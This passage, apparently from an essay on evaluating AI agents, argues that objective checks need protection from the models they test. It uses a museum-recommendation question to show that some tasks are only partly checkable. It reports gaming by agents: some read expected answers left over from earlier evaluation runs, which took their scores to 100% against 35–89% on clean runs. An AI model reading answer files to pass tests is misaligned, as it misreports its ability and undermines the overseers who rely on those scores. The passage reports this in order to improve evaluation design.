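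Objective checks need protection from the models they test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes early runs in which agents could open files left over from previous evaluations, and some read the expected answers. Those runs scored 100%, while clean runs of the same test suites scored between 35% and 89%.

Many tasks are only partly checkable. For the Vienna question, a program can compare the recommended museum's Monday hours with an official listing and check for step-free access if the visitor asked for it. It can't check whether a visitor with one free hour would rather have gone somewhere else.
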